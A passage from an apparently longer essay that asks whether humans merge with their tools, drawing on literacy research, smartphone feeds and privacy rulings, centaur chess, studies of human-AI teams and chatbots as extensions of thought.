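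Dehaene and colleagues also found that the brain area that responds to words responded slightly less to faces in readers than in non-readers of similar social background, mainly when the readers had learned as children. They wondered whether learning to read weakens people's ability to recognise faces. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019) looked for such an effect in a larger study of people with varying levels of literacy, *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*. Reading did no harm to the size or location of the areas for faces, houses or tools, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*. Eviatar and Huettig even list face recognition among the abilities that literacy improves.

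Comparisons like these can mislead if readers and non-readers already differed before the readers learned to read, so it helps to also study people as they learn. *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates* (Skeide, Kumar et al., 2017) found that after illiterate adults spent six months learning to read, their cortex communicated differently with deeper parts of the visual system.

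These changes are all in the reader's brain, but the claim that a tool becomes part of its user is about the page. A literate person who loses every book and pen keeps the altered visual cortex. Ong is clearly right that writing has become part of us in the sense of the skill of reading and writing. Whether the paper is also part of us remains disputed, as it does for Otto's notebook.

### From writing to AI

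Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, used the example of writing to argue for merging in his early 2024 essay *Humanity's Next Leap*. He claimed that before writing existed, people could not keep track of their previous thoughts, so they could make only the simplest deductions. He called writing "an early and radical step in the fusion of tool and toolmaker" and wondered whether AI might be a bit like it. He predicted that everyone would soon have an AI assistant, then something like a company of ten, then of a thousand. He thought directing them would change how our minds work, as writing had, and let us think more abstractly.

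Ball then turned to Altman's merge, which he thought had started long ago. He thought it already included his earphones, which were altering the sounds around him as he wrote. Devices that read brain signals might come next, though he thought a better user interface might be enough, since writing had changed brains without any implant. He expected people who merged to outcompete those who did not, "perhaps comically so", and wanted governments to protect anyone who opted out. Like Altman, he advised people to merge further, because he thought humans might otherwise lose their primacy.

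His account of life before writing looks too strong in light of the Vai results. Some people who could not read reasoned as well on the tests as people who could, although they lived in a society that had writing. The brain changes also came from learning a difficult skill. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that reading takes years to master because it repurposes visual, language and motor systems that did not evolve for it. Giving orders to an assistant in ordinary speech requires no comparable training, so we can't assume it would change a brain in the same way.

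Ball's image of the company raises a bigger difficulty. Employees make decisions and work while the boss is asleep, whereas a page has no aims and does nothing while nobody is reading it. Ball expected the AI systems to interact in ways that we might not understand in detail. One can believe that tools have always shaped human minds and still think that AI breaks the pattern. *Becoming human in the age of AI* (Högberg, 2026) traces how humans and their tools have developed together since the first known stone tools, about 3.3 million years ago. Högberg expects this to continue with AI, but he also thinks that humans and AI are on distinct evolutionary paths, and he compares meeting this new kind of intelligence to our ancestors' encounters with Neanderthals.

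### Whose purposes writing has served

A text has no aims of its own, but its writer's aims have often conflicted with the interests of the people it describes. Egyptian scribes were tallying the wheat harvest by about 1400 BC, as a picture in the Wilson Quarterly shows. Scholars once thought that early writing did little more than extend political rule, but they now consider that view too narrow. Difficult scripts made it easier for a few people to keep the power that came with writing. According to Goody (1968), in *Literacy in Traditional Societies*, a reader of Chinese needed to know at least 3,000 characters, and full proficiency normally took about twenty years.

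The Vai used writing in both ways. They kept lists of who had brought what to a funeral so they could return the gifts fairly. The more expert writers also recorded house-tax payments, headcounts and who had worked on the roads. Some chiefs employed clerks to record court cases in English, which very few villagers could read. A tax list affects the villagers whose houses are on it, whether or not they can read it. They have not merged with the list in any useful sense, and it extends somebody else's memory. The claim that humans merged with writing leaves out this difference between the people who keep records and the people listed in them.

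### Socrates and false alarms

People who worry about AI often hear that Socrates worried about writing, that writing turned out well, and that their own fears will look just as quaint. This reply has some force against the fear that AI will ruin our memories, because Thamus made nearly the same forecast about writing and it did poorly. But a single failed forecast is weak evidence, and Socrates was right that a written page cannot answer questions. The people who now say that writing turned out well can also all read, which is the bias Ong warned about.

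The success of writing is almost no evidence against the fear that AI will take decisions out of human hands, because neither King Thamus nor Socrates suggested that letters might act on their own. To judge that fear, we would need past cases in which people feared a tool would take over their decisions and the tool could have done so. Thamus also didn't raise the reasonable concern that officials would use writing to count and tax people.

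### Dependence, goals, checking and independence

How much people would lose without writing depends on what they use it for. A Vai village in the 1970s would have lost its funeral accounts and private letters, but farming would have continued and news would still have travelled by word of mouth. Villagers who couldn't read got by with the help of scribes. A modern city would lose its contracts, its medical records and most of its law. Each generation has to learn to write, much as it learns a language, because the skill isn't inherited genetically.

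Writing serves the purposes of whoever writes or commissions the text, and readers may then use it for purposes of their own.

A text is fairly easy to check because it stays the same while people examine it. Readers can go back a page, compare two accounts or ask a neighbour, and the Vai regularly argued over whether someone had written a character correctly. Most readers, unlike Otto, can also compare the page with their own memories. But someone has to interpret the text, and a villager who could not read English had to trust the clerk about what was in the court record.

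Writing has almost no independence from people, since a text can outlast its writer by thousands of years but has no effect without a reader. The Vai script shows this especially clearly because it has no spaces between words and does not mark tone, which can change a word's meaning. Someone who receives a letter in Vai has to say the syllables aloud, trying different tones and vowel lengths, until they recognize the words.

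## The smartphone and software that serves someone else

Most people who say humans are already cyborgs are thinking of the phone. Like Otto's notebook, it is nearly always within reach, and it holds far more. But companies earn money from what people do on their phones and can change the software long after the sale, whereas nobody else had a stake in what Otto wrote down.

### The visitor from Mars

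In *Riley v. California* (2014), a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on police searches, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". The ruling did not address the cyborg claim, though the remark sounds like support for it.

Police had stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags, found two guns in his car and arrested him. They searched his phone and found photographs of him beside a car that they connected with a shooting. Prosecutors used some of the photographs at his trial, and he received a sentence of 15 years to life. Officers may normally search an arrested person's pockets without a warrant, in case the person is armed or tries to destroy evidence. The Court held unanimously that this rule does not cover the data on a phone. Data can't injure an officer, and a phone usually reveals more about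 someone than a search of the whole house would. Police therefore generally need a warrant to search a phone, except in emergencies.

The Court did not decide that a phone is part of its owner. Roberts compared phones to diaries, albums and a trunk full of letters, which are all things people own. Calling the phone part of Riley's body would not have won his case, because the existing rule already let officers search the person they had arrested. Chalmers goes further. In a passage that Stronge (2026) quotes in *The ethics of extension*, he applies the point about taking Otto's notebook to phones, and says that stealing a phone would be closer to assault than to theft.

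*Riley* also restrained only the government, because the constitutional right that protected Riley does not bind companies. Lawyers suing Facebook could still use the ruling to help argue that browsing histories are private. They sent it to their own judge a day after it was issued because Roberts had written that a browsing history can expose someone's private concerns (*In Re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation*, 2014).

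Twelve years later the Court dealt with data that a company held. Google's Location History service recorded the location of a user's phone about every two minutes. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime, and so identified Okello Chatrie (U.S. Supreme Court, *Chatrie v. United States*, 2026). The Court ruled 6–3 that the police had carried out a search, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy by "doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). Neither ruling stops a company from compiling such a record.

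### What happens when the phone is out of reach

Psychologists have tried to measure how much people depend on phones and search engines, and several well-known results have turned out weaker than they first looked.

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) reported four experiments in *Google Effects on Memory*. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements later remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. In another, the computer filed each statement in one of six folders, and people recalled 49 per cent of the folders but only 23 per cent of the statements. This suggests that we remember where to find a fact instead of the fact itself, though it is also easier to come up with one of six short folder names than a whole sentence.

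The experiment that failed to replicate was a different one from the same paper. Sparrow and her colleagues had found that after hard trivia questions, people were slower to name the colour in which a word such as "Google" was printed, as if the questions had made them think of searching. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from leading journals for *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments* and did not find this effect. The result about saving has held up better, though Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remember saved information less well only if they have reason to trust the saving process. We would expect the same of Otto, who relies on his notebook because it has proved reliable.

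*Google effects on memory*, a meta-analysis by Gong and Yang (2024), found that the effects were stronger when people searched on phones than on computers, and weaker in people who already knew more. But it combined measures as different as mental effort and confidence in one's own memory, so its results don't measure how much people forget because they can look things up.

In *Brain Drain*, Ward, Duke and colleagues (2017) tested whether a phone distracts people even when they are not using it. They had more than 500 students silence their phones and leave them on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room, then take tests of working memory and reasoning. Students whose phones were in another room did better than those with phones on the desk, although most students said the phone had made no difference to them. Later research suggests that any effect is small. Ruiz Pardo and Minda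 (2022) failed to replicate the 2017 result. A meta-analysis by Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023) found a small harmful effect overall, and another by Parry (2024) found little effect on anything except working memory.

Taking away the internet connection seems to matter more. For *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 people to install an app that blocked all mobile internet for two weeks. The volunteers could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group began at once, while a comparison group used their phones as usual and began later. Average phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. People's mental health and well-being improved, and their ability to sustain attention rose by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing. They also spent more time exercising, being outdoors and being with other people.

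The researchers also reported that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of the three main outcomes. About 88 per cent would do so by chance if each outcome were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. The comparison with the waiting group is much better evidence, though participants knew when their internet was off, and people who volunteer for such a study probably expect to benefit.

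Only about a quarter of the participants kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. All of them had signed up to do without mobile internet, so they must have found it inconvenient to be without, hard to resist, or both. Otto needed his notebook and was better off with it, whereas many phone users seem to find mobile internet hard to give up but feel better once they do.

### How a feed chooses

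One possible reason is that many popular apps rely on recommendation systems, programs that choose which posts or videos to show a person next. A typical system records what each user watched, skipped and shared. It uses these records to estimate how the user will respond to each available item, and puts the items with the highest scores first.

What the user sees next depends on what the company has set the system to score. Suppose a woman opens a video app to find out how to mend a dripping tap. A clear repair video would let her leave after two minutes, while a run of clips of strangers quarrelling would probably keep her watching for forty. If the company earns money from advertisements between clips and has the system rank by expected viewing time, the quarrels come first. On another evening she might want to be entertained, and the same ranking would suit her well. The company has to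 give her interests some weight, because the app must be useful enough for her to come back, but it decides what the system optimizes for.

Altman made the same complaint in 2017 when he wrote that phones control us. A feed that keeps a phone's owner up until one in the morning may be working as its designers intended, unlike a navigation error that sends her to the wrong shop.

### Parts of our minds, or parasites?

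The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compare phones to parasites in *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?* (2025). In *The six-legged smart phone*, their summary in Open Forum, they define a parasite as a species that benefits from living closely with another species, its host, and harms it. Head lice feed on our blood, make us itch and give us no benefit. Gut bacteria also take nutrients from us, but they help with digestion and immunity, so biologists call that relationship a mutualism.

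Brown and Brooks think that the relationship between people and phones began as a mutualism, which benefited both. Phones helped people keep in touch and find their way, and philosophers reasonably described them as extensions of the mind. As phones became hard to do without, some of the most popular apps came to serve their makers and advertisers more than their users, who lost sleep and had weaker friendships and worse moods as a result. Such shifts are common in nature and can go in either direction. Downes (2025) quotes the paper's description of phones as "symbiotic partners" whose activity partly reflects what the companies behind them want.

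The comparison is not exact. A louse benefits from its host, but the company, not the phone, benefits from the phone's user, so the phone is more like the louse's mouthparts. It is also hard to say whether a given person is worse off overall. In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, Brown stresses how much phones have helped people with disabilities or diabetes, and she recommends asking who benefits from a particular use. The label "parasite" fits particular apps or occasions of use better than it fits phones in general.

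The comparison is mainly useful for what it suggests about remedies. On the Great Barrier Reef, small fish called cleaner wrasse eat the parasites and dead skin of larger fish. Sometimes a wrasse cheats by biting the larger fish, which may then chase it or stop visiting. Biologists call this policing, and it requires the host to notice the exploitation and be able to respond. Brown and Brooks think phone users are badly placed to do either. Companies don't publicise how they keep people scrolling, and a person who wants to leave may still need the phone for banking and government services. So Brown and Brooks favour collective measures, such as Australia's ban on social media for children under a certain age and limits on addictive features and the sale of personal data.

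The blocking experiment gives them some support, since so few volunteers managed to keep the block on. But it also suggests that individuals are not helpless, because a single app that anybody could install halved the time people spent on their phones.

### Hostile scaffolding

In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett explain more precisely how a tool can work against its user. They define cognitive scaffolding as external structure that changes the mental demands of a task. It is benign if it serves the person doing the task, as a wall calendar does, and hostile if it undermines that person's interests and thereby serves somebody else's. A calendar that wastes its owner's time is not hostile just because a rival happens to benefit. It is hostile only if the rival helped bring this about, for example by recommending the calendar in the hope that it would waste the owner's time.

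Their main example is the slot machine. On the early mechanical machines, a player who watched the reels for long enough could estimate the odds fairly well. In later machines, a random number generator determines the result, and the reels only display it. Suppose that each of three reels has 20 visible stops, one of which shows the jackpot symbol. A player who judges by the reels will think the chance of a jackpot is 1 in 8,000. But if the generator picks from 64 numbers for each reel, and only one of them leads to the jackpot symbol, the real chance is 1 in 262,144. Most of the other numbers lead to blanks, and many of these can be the blanks right beside the jackpot symbol, so the player repeatedly seems to miss by one stop. The 1984 patent for this method stated openly that a machine should appear to offer better chances than it does.

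Casinos also keep detailed records of how each customer plays. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned a system to predict the "pain point" at which a player would give up and send over an employee with vouchers just before it. Players disliked the interruption, so machines now hand out credits directly. Timms and Spurrett call such scaffolding deep, because much of the information processing that shapes the player's decision whether to stop happens outside the player's head. The casino has arranged the surroundings so that players more often keep playing.

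Sterelny had warned that other people could tamper with Otto's notebook, but he doubted that this could happen much with tools the public shares. Someone who put up false underground maps to mislead one passenger would spend far more than he gained, and other passengers would soon notice. Timms and Spurrett reply that these limits don't apply to casinos and phones. A casino controls everything around the player. An app can show each user something different, record how she responds and adjust what comes next, and she carries the device with her. Their evidence about slot machines is detailed and comes partly from the industry's own patents. For phones, they rely mostly on similarities to the gambling business. Companies that sell advertising also earn more the longer people stay, and their users also have to decide when to stop.

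### Whether a harmful thing can be part of a mind

The title of Brown and Brooks's paper suggests that phones are either parts of our minds or parasites, but Timms and Spurrett don't think we have to choose. They leave aside the question of where minds end, but they treat deep scaffolding as a way thinking extends beyond the body, and they argue that such scaffolding can be hostile. A part of the mind inside the head can certainly do harm. A man who goes back five times to check that he has locked the door would be better off without the compulsion, but it is still part of his mind.

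But the compulsion, unlike the feed, doesn't serve anyone else, and Clark could use that difference to argue that the feed is not part of the mind. He excluded the rain on his window because it did not belong to any system that exists to help him think, and a feed built to sell advertising arguably doesn't either. On this view, the phone's contacts list may be part of its owner's mind, as Otto's addresses are part of his, while the feed is not.

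Bruineberg and Fabry point out in *Extended mind-wandering* that philosophers have concentrated on phones as aids to particular tasks, such as remembering or navigating, whereas much everyday phone use has no task. Otto opened his notebook to get to a museum, but somebody scrolling through a feed at a bus stop may not be trying to do anything, so we can learn little about her from the argument about Otto.

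Other writers accept that the phone is part of the mind and conclude that this makes company control more serious. Stronge objects that Chalmers groups Google with books, cars and furnaces, although Google profits each time people use it. If the phone is part of my mind, Stronge says, I pay rent for that part and find advertisements in it. He wants public or cooperative ownership of such technology and more say for users in its design. That would remove the advertiser, but a public owner can also have its own purposes. The police in *Chatrie* wanted the records that Google had collected.

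This is a problem for anyone who uses the phone to argue that AI is just an extension of us. If the feed isn't part of the mind, much of what people do on their phones isn't an example of people merging with machines. If the feed is part of the mind, then something can be part of a person and still steer her towards what a company wants, so being part of us wouldn't be enough to make a future AI system safe.

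### The four questions for the phone

The effect of losing a phone depends on how many of its functions a person loses. Volunteers who gave up only mobile internet mostly felt better, but someone who loses the whole device may lose access to a bank account, years of photographs and help managing an illness.

A smartphone's alarm clock and contacts list serve its owner, while a feed serves both the owner and the company that runs it. When their interests conflict, the ranking follows the company's target. If a feed gets people to watch for longer than they want, it already has a goal of its own in the sense used here, although people at the company chose that goal.

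Owners can check some of the information on their phones. They find out that a map is wrong when they follow it, and that a number is wrong when a stranger answers. A feed is much harder to check because users can't see what it left out or why. Comparing notes with a neighbour who has the same app helps less than it would if both had read the same page, because the app shows them different things.

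If Otto had left his notebook on a bus, it would have done nothing, but a phone left there in 2019 with Location History switched on would have kept reporting its location to Google until the battery ran out. The systems that choose what people see would have kept running even after that, because they don't depend on any one user. If all their millions of users left, though, they would have nothing to rank and nobody to show it to.

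## Human-computer chess teams and what happens when the machine is better

When a feed harms its user, we can blame the aims of the company behind it. But a chess engine, a program that searches for the best move, is built to win the game, which is also the aim of the player who consults it. If the player still ends up with nothing useful to do, it is because the engine plays better.

Chess also gave many people the idea that humans and AI would do best together. For some years, teams of people and engines beat engines playing alone, and writers predicted the same for work in general.

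### From León to the amateurs of 2005

In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at the same time and beat them all. Twelve years later, as world champion, he lost a match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue. Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that people and computers seemed to him to have opposite strengths, so he proposed a match in which each player could consult a computer. He played it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with a PC each they drew 3–3. The computers caught tactical blunders for both men, so Kasparov's superior calculation no longer gave him an advantage.

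In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop could beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Groups of grandmasters entered with several computers each, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, whereas a grandmaster normally needs 2500.

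Kasparov attributed the amateurs' success to their skill in getting the computers to look deeply into positions. He concluded that weak players with a machine and a good process could beat both a strong computer and strong players who had a machine but a worse process. The economist Tyler Cowen took up the idea in *Average Is Over*, a book about the future of work. But the amateurs knew far less chess than the grandmasters they beat, so the skill that mattered in 2005 was already largely skill at running engines.

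### How much the person added

Sponsors paid for eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the teams' moves with those of computers playing by themselves in the same years, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate both. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best. Their average error was slightly larger than that of the computers, some of which had more time to calculate.

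The best direct comparison comes from an online tournament in 2014 with 30 entrants. Its director, Arno Nickel, reported on the first 18 of its 29 rounds in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*. In 96 games against engines playing alone, the human-computer teams, which players call centaurs, won 24, drew 59 and lost 13. But one private engine on very powerful hardware played 30 of those games and scored exactly half the points. Against the other engines, the centaurs scored 38.5 points from 66 games, or 58 per cent.

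So people seemed to have an edge over ordinary engines but not over the best-equipped one. Even that edge may not have come from human judgement. A centaur could run several engines on several computers, and the centaurs played White, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games. The engines playing "alone" also had some human help, because people had prepared their opening moves. According to Nickel, people helped by choosing promising strategies and comparing engines that disagreed, but they also used up time and made operating mistakes.

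One game shows how hard it had become to catch an engine's error. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could have won with a queen check, but several engines rated the move as no better than a draw, and he trusted them. His opponent was running the engine Komodo and saw it find the winning move while Günes was still thinking. Günes would have needed a different engine or a longer search to find the win. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the move and another engine, Houdini, took 80 minutes.

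In the same year, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky tested whether a person could make up for a weaker engine. He used a 2008 version of Rybka, rated about 3050, against Stockfish 5, rated 3290. As he recounts in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (2014), he lost three games and drew one. The standard rating formula predicts a score of about 0.8 out of four for Rybka alone, so his score of 0.5 gives no sign that he helped, though four games are too few to be sure.

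His notes on the games are more informative than the score. In the second game he rightly rejected a capture that Rybka recommended. In the fourth he chose an opening that Rybka rated poorly, blocked the position and drew. But in the first game he closed one side of the board when Rybka correctly recommended opening it, and in the third he refused a sound exchange of knights and was soon losing. In the second game, tired, he copied a move that Rybka briefly rated well and gave up a probable draw.

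Freestyle chess then faded out. A player who writes as Ozymandias (2019) counted only three notable sponsored events after 2008, the last in 2017. In an interim table from that event, an entrant not labeled a centaur was half a point ahead of the best centaur, but Ozymandias warned that the labels might be wrong (Steamhammer and Ozymandias, online discussion, *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*).

### Correspondence chess today

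Correspondence players have far longer to think and may use any engine, so a person has the best possible chance to add something to the engine's play. Some still did in 2017. Jon Edwards, who later won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) how he prepared a surprise move that year for the reigning Russian champion. He thought of the move himself and confirmed it with an engine. Engines had overlooked it because a shallow search suggests that it loses a piece.

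He thinks engines based on neural networks have since almost ended such wins. He took the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one win came from a clerical error. In another game from that final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn. The next stage of the plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game still ended in a draw after 119 moves.

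The 33rd final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and ten wins, all of which resulted from the death of one of the players. Ten people shared the title. In the 2026 report, Tani wrote that 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

This is the best evidence that the human contribution to results has fallen to about zero at the highest level. If the finalists' judgement still mattered, and some had better judgement than others, we would expect somebody to win a game occasionally. The evidence is indirect, because no engine played alone for comparison. Chess may also end in a draw whenever both sides play well enough, in which case a person could still improve the moves without changing the result. The human contribution was real in 2005, small and hard to separate from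 hardware by 2014, and too small to decide a single game in the 33rd final. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern as saying that the centaur era in chess lasted "barely a decade".

The teams got stronger throughout. Edwards ran his old games through modern engines and found serious errors in almost all of those games. A player with an engine therefore has an enormous advantage over a player without one, but no evident advantage over the engine alone. Altman and Ball recommend merging with AI so that people do not lose out. Chess gives them reason to expect that people who merge will outcompete people who don't, but not that merged people will keep up with the machines.

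### When a correction helps

A little arithmetic shows why a person who improves a weak machine can spoil a strong one. Suppose a machine gives the right answer with probability *a*. A person reviews its answers, repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *w* of the right ones. The team is then right with probability

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

This is greater than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *aw*, which means that the person helps only if

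*r*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

For a person to improve on a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time, the share of its wrong answers they correct must be more than 4 times the share of its right answers they spoil. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, the first share must be more than 99 times the second.

A hypothetical reviewer checks 10,000 answers, correcting 30 per cent of the wrong ones and spoiling 5 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of 6.

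| Machine's accuracy | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 600 | 400 | +200 |
| 90% | 300 | 450 | −150 |
| 99% | 30 | 495 | −465 |

As the machine's accuracy rises from row to row, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, even though the reviewer gets no worse. Once the machine's accuracy passes about 86 per cent, the reviewer spoils more answers than they correct.

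A sensible reviewer would intervene less often as the machine improved, which lowers *w* but usually lowers *r* as well, and a reviewer who never intervenes has no effect. A better approach is to review only the doubtful answers. If the machine is right 60 per cent of the time on some group of hard cases, a ratio above 1.5 is enough for those cases, but someone has to be able to identify them.

The formula also counts all mistakes equally. If missing a wrong answer does 100 times as much harm as spoiling a right one, the required ratio at 99 per cent accuracy falls from 99 to 0.99. This is a good reason to keep a person who can stop a machine before a rare disaster, even if that person makes its ordinary work slightly worse.

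### Doctors, recruiters and programmers

When Gwern's remark appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that we can't generalise from games with fixed rules and no hidden information to everything people do. Gwern answered that, in that case, Kasparov and Cowen shouldn't have generalised from the same games when human-computer teams were winning. Both points are fair, so we need evidence from other kinds of work.

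In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises their findings. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. Where the person was better than the AI, the team beat them both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse by 0.54. We would expect this pattern from the inequality. However, most of these systems were simple classifiers that predate today's models, and results varied enormously between experiments, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

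Goh and colleagues (2024) found something similar in medicine. They gave doctors diagnostic cases, and those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92. If we treat the scores roughly as shares of right answers, doctors with GPT-4 got over a sixth fewer right than the model did alone. Some may have rejected its good answers, and others may never have seen them because they asked it poor questions.

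People also miss errors. When Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, the radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent, though it fell less among the more experienced. If a radiologist corrected 45 per cent of the errors made by a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, the checking would improve overall accuracy only if the radiologist spoiled fewer than about one in 220 of the machine's right answers.

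People may also correct a smaller share of the machine's errors because the machine is good. Dell'Acqua (2022) found that recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Margondai and colleagues add that language models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right, so a reviewer cannot use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers need checking.

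More recent studies suggest that the benefit depends heavily on who gets the help. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of novice customer-support agents by roughly 30 per cent or more. Computers had likewise closed the gap between Topalov and Kasparov in León. But Becker and colleagues (2025) found that 16 very experienced programmers, working on software they knew well, were 19 per cent slower with the AI tools of early 2025. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are out of date, but the misjudgement is a reason to doubt people's own impressions of how well they work with a machine.

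Better arrangements can help. Margondai and colleagues (2026) report that, in a study of 557 decision-makers in organisations, features that made an AI system more transparent improved people's sense of when to trust it but also made many of them feel less autonomous. Khan and colleagues (2024) had capable models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, and the judge's accuracy rose from 60 to 88 per cent when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Other researchers found that the gain shrank or disappeared in different settings. These methods raise the share of errors that people catch, but the required ratio keeps rising as the machine improves.

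### Choosing the aim

Some people accept all this but reply that humans will still choose the task and the aim, because somebody has to decide what is worth doing, however good machines are at finding answers. Margondai and colleagues think "judgement" covers two abilities, deciding what one wants and checking what one gets. Without practice, people may lose the ability to check, but there is no obvious reason why they would stop knowing what they want.

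Chess supports this reply up to a point. People still enjoy playing and watching each other, even though engines are stronger. The correspondence federation's preliminaries attracted 221 players in 2026, up from 180 the year before, although players could expect many draws in the final. Naroditsky ended the account of his defeat by saying he was going "back to human chess".

But a patient mostly wants to get better, and cares much less who makes the diagnosis. If she has to choose between a drug that may prolong her life and one with milder side effects, only she can say how much each benefit matters to her. If a machine supplies the estimates of the drugs' effects and neither she nor her doctor can check them, a wrong estimate can lead her to choose a drug she would otherwise have refused.

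People also often discover what they want by reading a proposal. A man who asks for a cheaper household budget may realise only when he reads it that he wasn't willing to give up the train fare to see his mother. He has to understand the budget to notice that the fare is missing. A chess player at least learns from the result whether the aim was met, but a bad plan outside chess may look successful for years. Green (2022) examined 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people mostly could not provide the required oversight.

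So the right to choose the aim is worth having, but it loses much of its value if people can't tell whether the machine has achieved that aim. Choosing the aim is also poor evidence that human and machine have merged, just as a client doesn't merge with a builder by telling him what kind of house she wants and leaving him to build it.

### The four questions for the chess team

A correspondence player who lost access to engines would still know how to play but would have little chance against opponents who kept theirs. Such players therefore depend heavily on engines in competition but little elsewhere. Kasparov even thought engines had helped train strong players in countries with few coaches.

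The engine serves the player's goal of winning. In Naroditsky's drawn game, Stockfish moved its pieces back and forth for about 50 moves because it wrongly evaluated its position as better, but nobody else gained from that mistake.

The weak point of human-computer teams is now the human's ability to check the engine. A grandmaster in 2014 could still spot some of an engine's errors, especially in blocked positions. A player today mostly checks an engine with a second engine or a longer search. The game's result is a further check, but it comes too late and doesn't show which move was bad.

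Unlike a notebook or a letter, an engine can play a whole game without a person. Some centaurs in the 2014 tournament left an engine to play for them when they had other obligations. People still had to enter the tournament and keep the computers running, and none of the engines did anything to ensure there would be another game.

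## Chatbots as extensions of thought

A chess engine proposes moves toward a fixed aim, but a chatbot can also propose the aim. Suppose a woman with a damp bedroom wall asks a chatbot to help her write to her landlord. It drafts a polite letter, suggests asking for a lower rent, which had not occurred to her, and adds that the law gives the landlord fourteen days to respond. Otto's notebook, by contrast, could only give back what Otto had put into it. If the woman signs the letter, it is hard to say how much of the thinking behind it was hers, and harder still to say whether the chatbot was part of her mind at the time.

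### Clark's answer and the problem of trust

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems, and that remembering this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. He thinks generative AI continues what people have long done. This repeats the argument of *Natural-Born Cyborgs* but adds advice. According to Adhikari's *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that stop outside help from degrading a person's own thinking. We should be as careful about which parts of our thinking we let an AI system do as we are about what we let into our heads.

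The advice is sensible, but following it seems to undo the extension. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". Otto's notebook counted as part of his mind partly because he automatically endorsed what he read in it. If the woman with the damp wall looks up the fourteen days, she finds that the chatbot got the law wrong and deletes the sentence. She has then treated the chatbot like a well-read neighbour, whose advice is useful but who isn't part of her mind. If she sends her landlord the false statement without checking it, the chatbot comes closer to meeting Clark and Chalmers's condition.

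The requirement that Otto had consciously endorsed the information fits a chatbot even less well, because the woman had never considered how long landlords have to respond. Without that requirement, she would already believe whatever the chatbot would tell her if she asked, which is Rupert's problem with the telephone directory again. She might even believe contradictory things, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days.

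Clark could reply that people don't trust their own memories blindly either. A man who half remembers turning off the oven goes back to look, and the memory is still his. Perhaps endorsement needs to be automatic only where experience has shown that it is safe. A translator who has worked with a chatbot for a year might accept its spelling without a thought but check every idiom. The chatbot would then extend the translator's mind when it corrects spelling, but the translator would only be consulting it about idioms. This seems right, but it counts only the less interesting things chatbots do as extensions of thought. People who talk about merging with AI usually have ideas and judgements in mind, and a careful user checks those.

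The problem would shrink if chatbots became as reliable as a healthy memory, because checking them would then be mostly a waste of time. People already check chatbots less when they trust them more. In a survey that Margondai and colleagues describe, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI, and those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. This is reasonable if the AI is reliable but risky otherwise, and the survey doesn't show which was the case for these workers.

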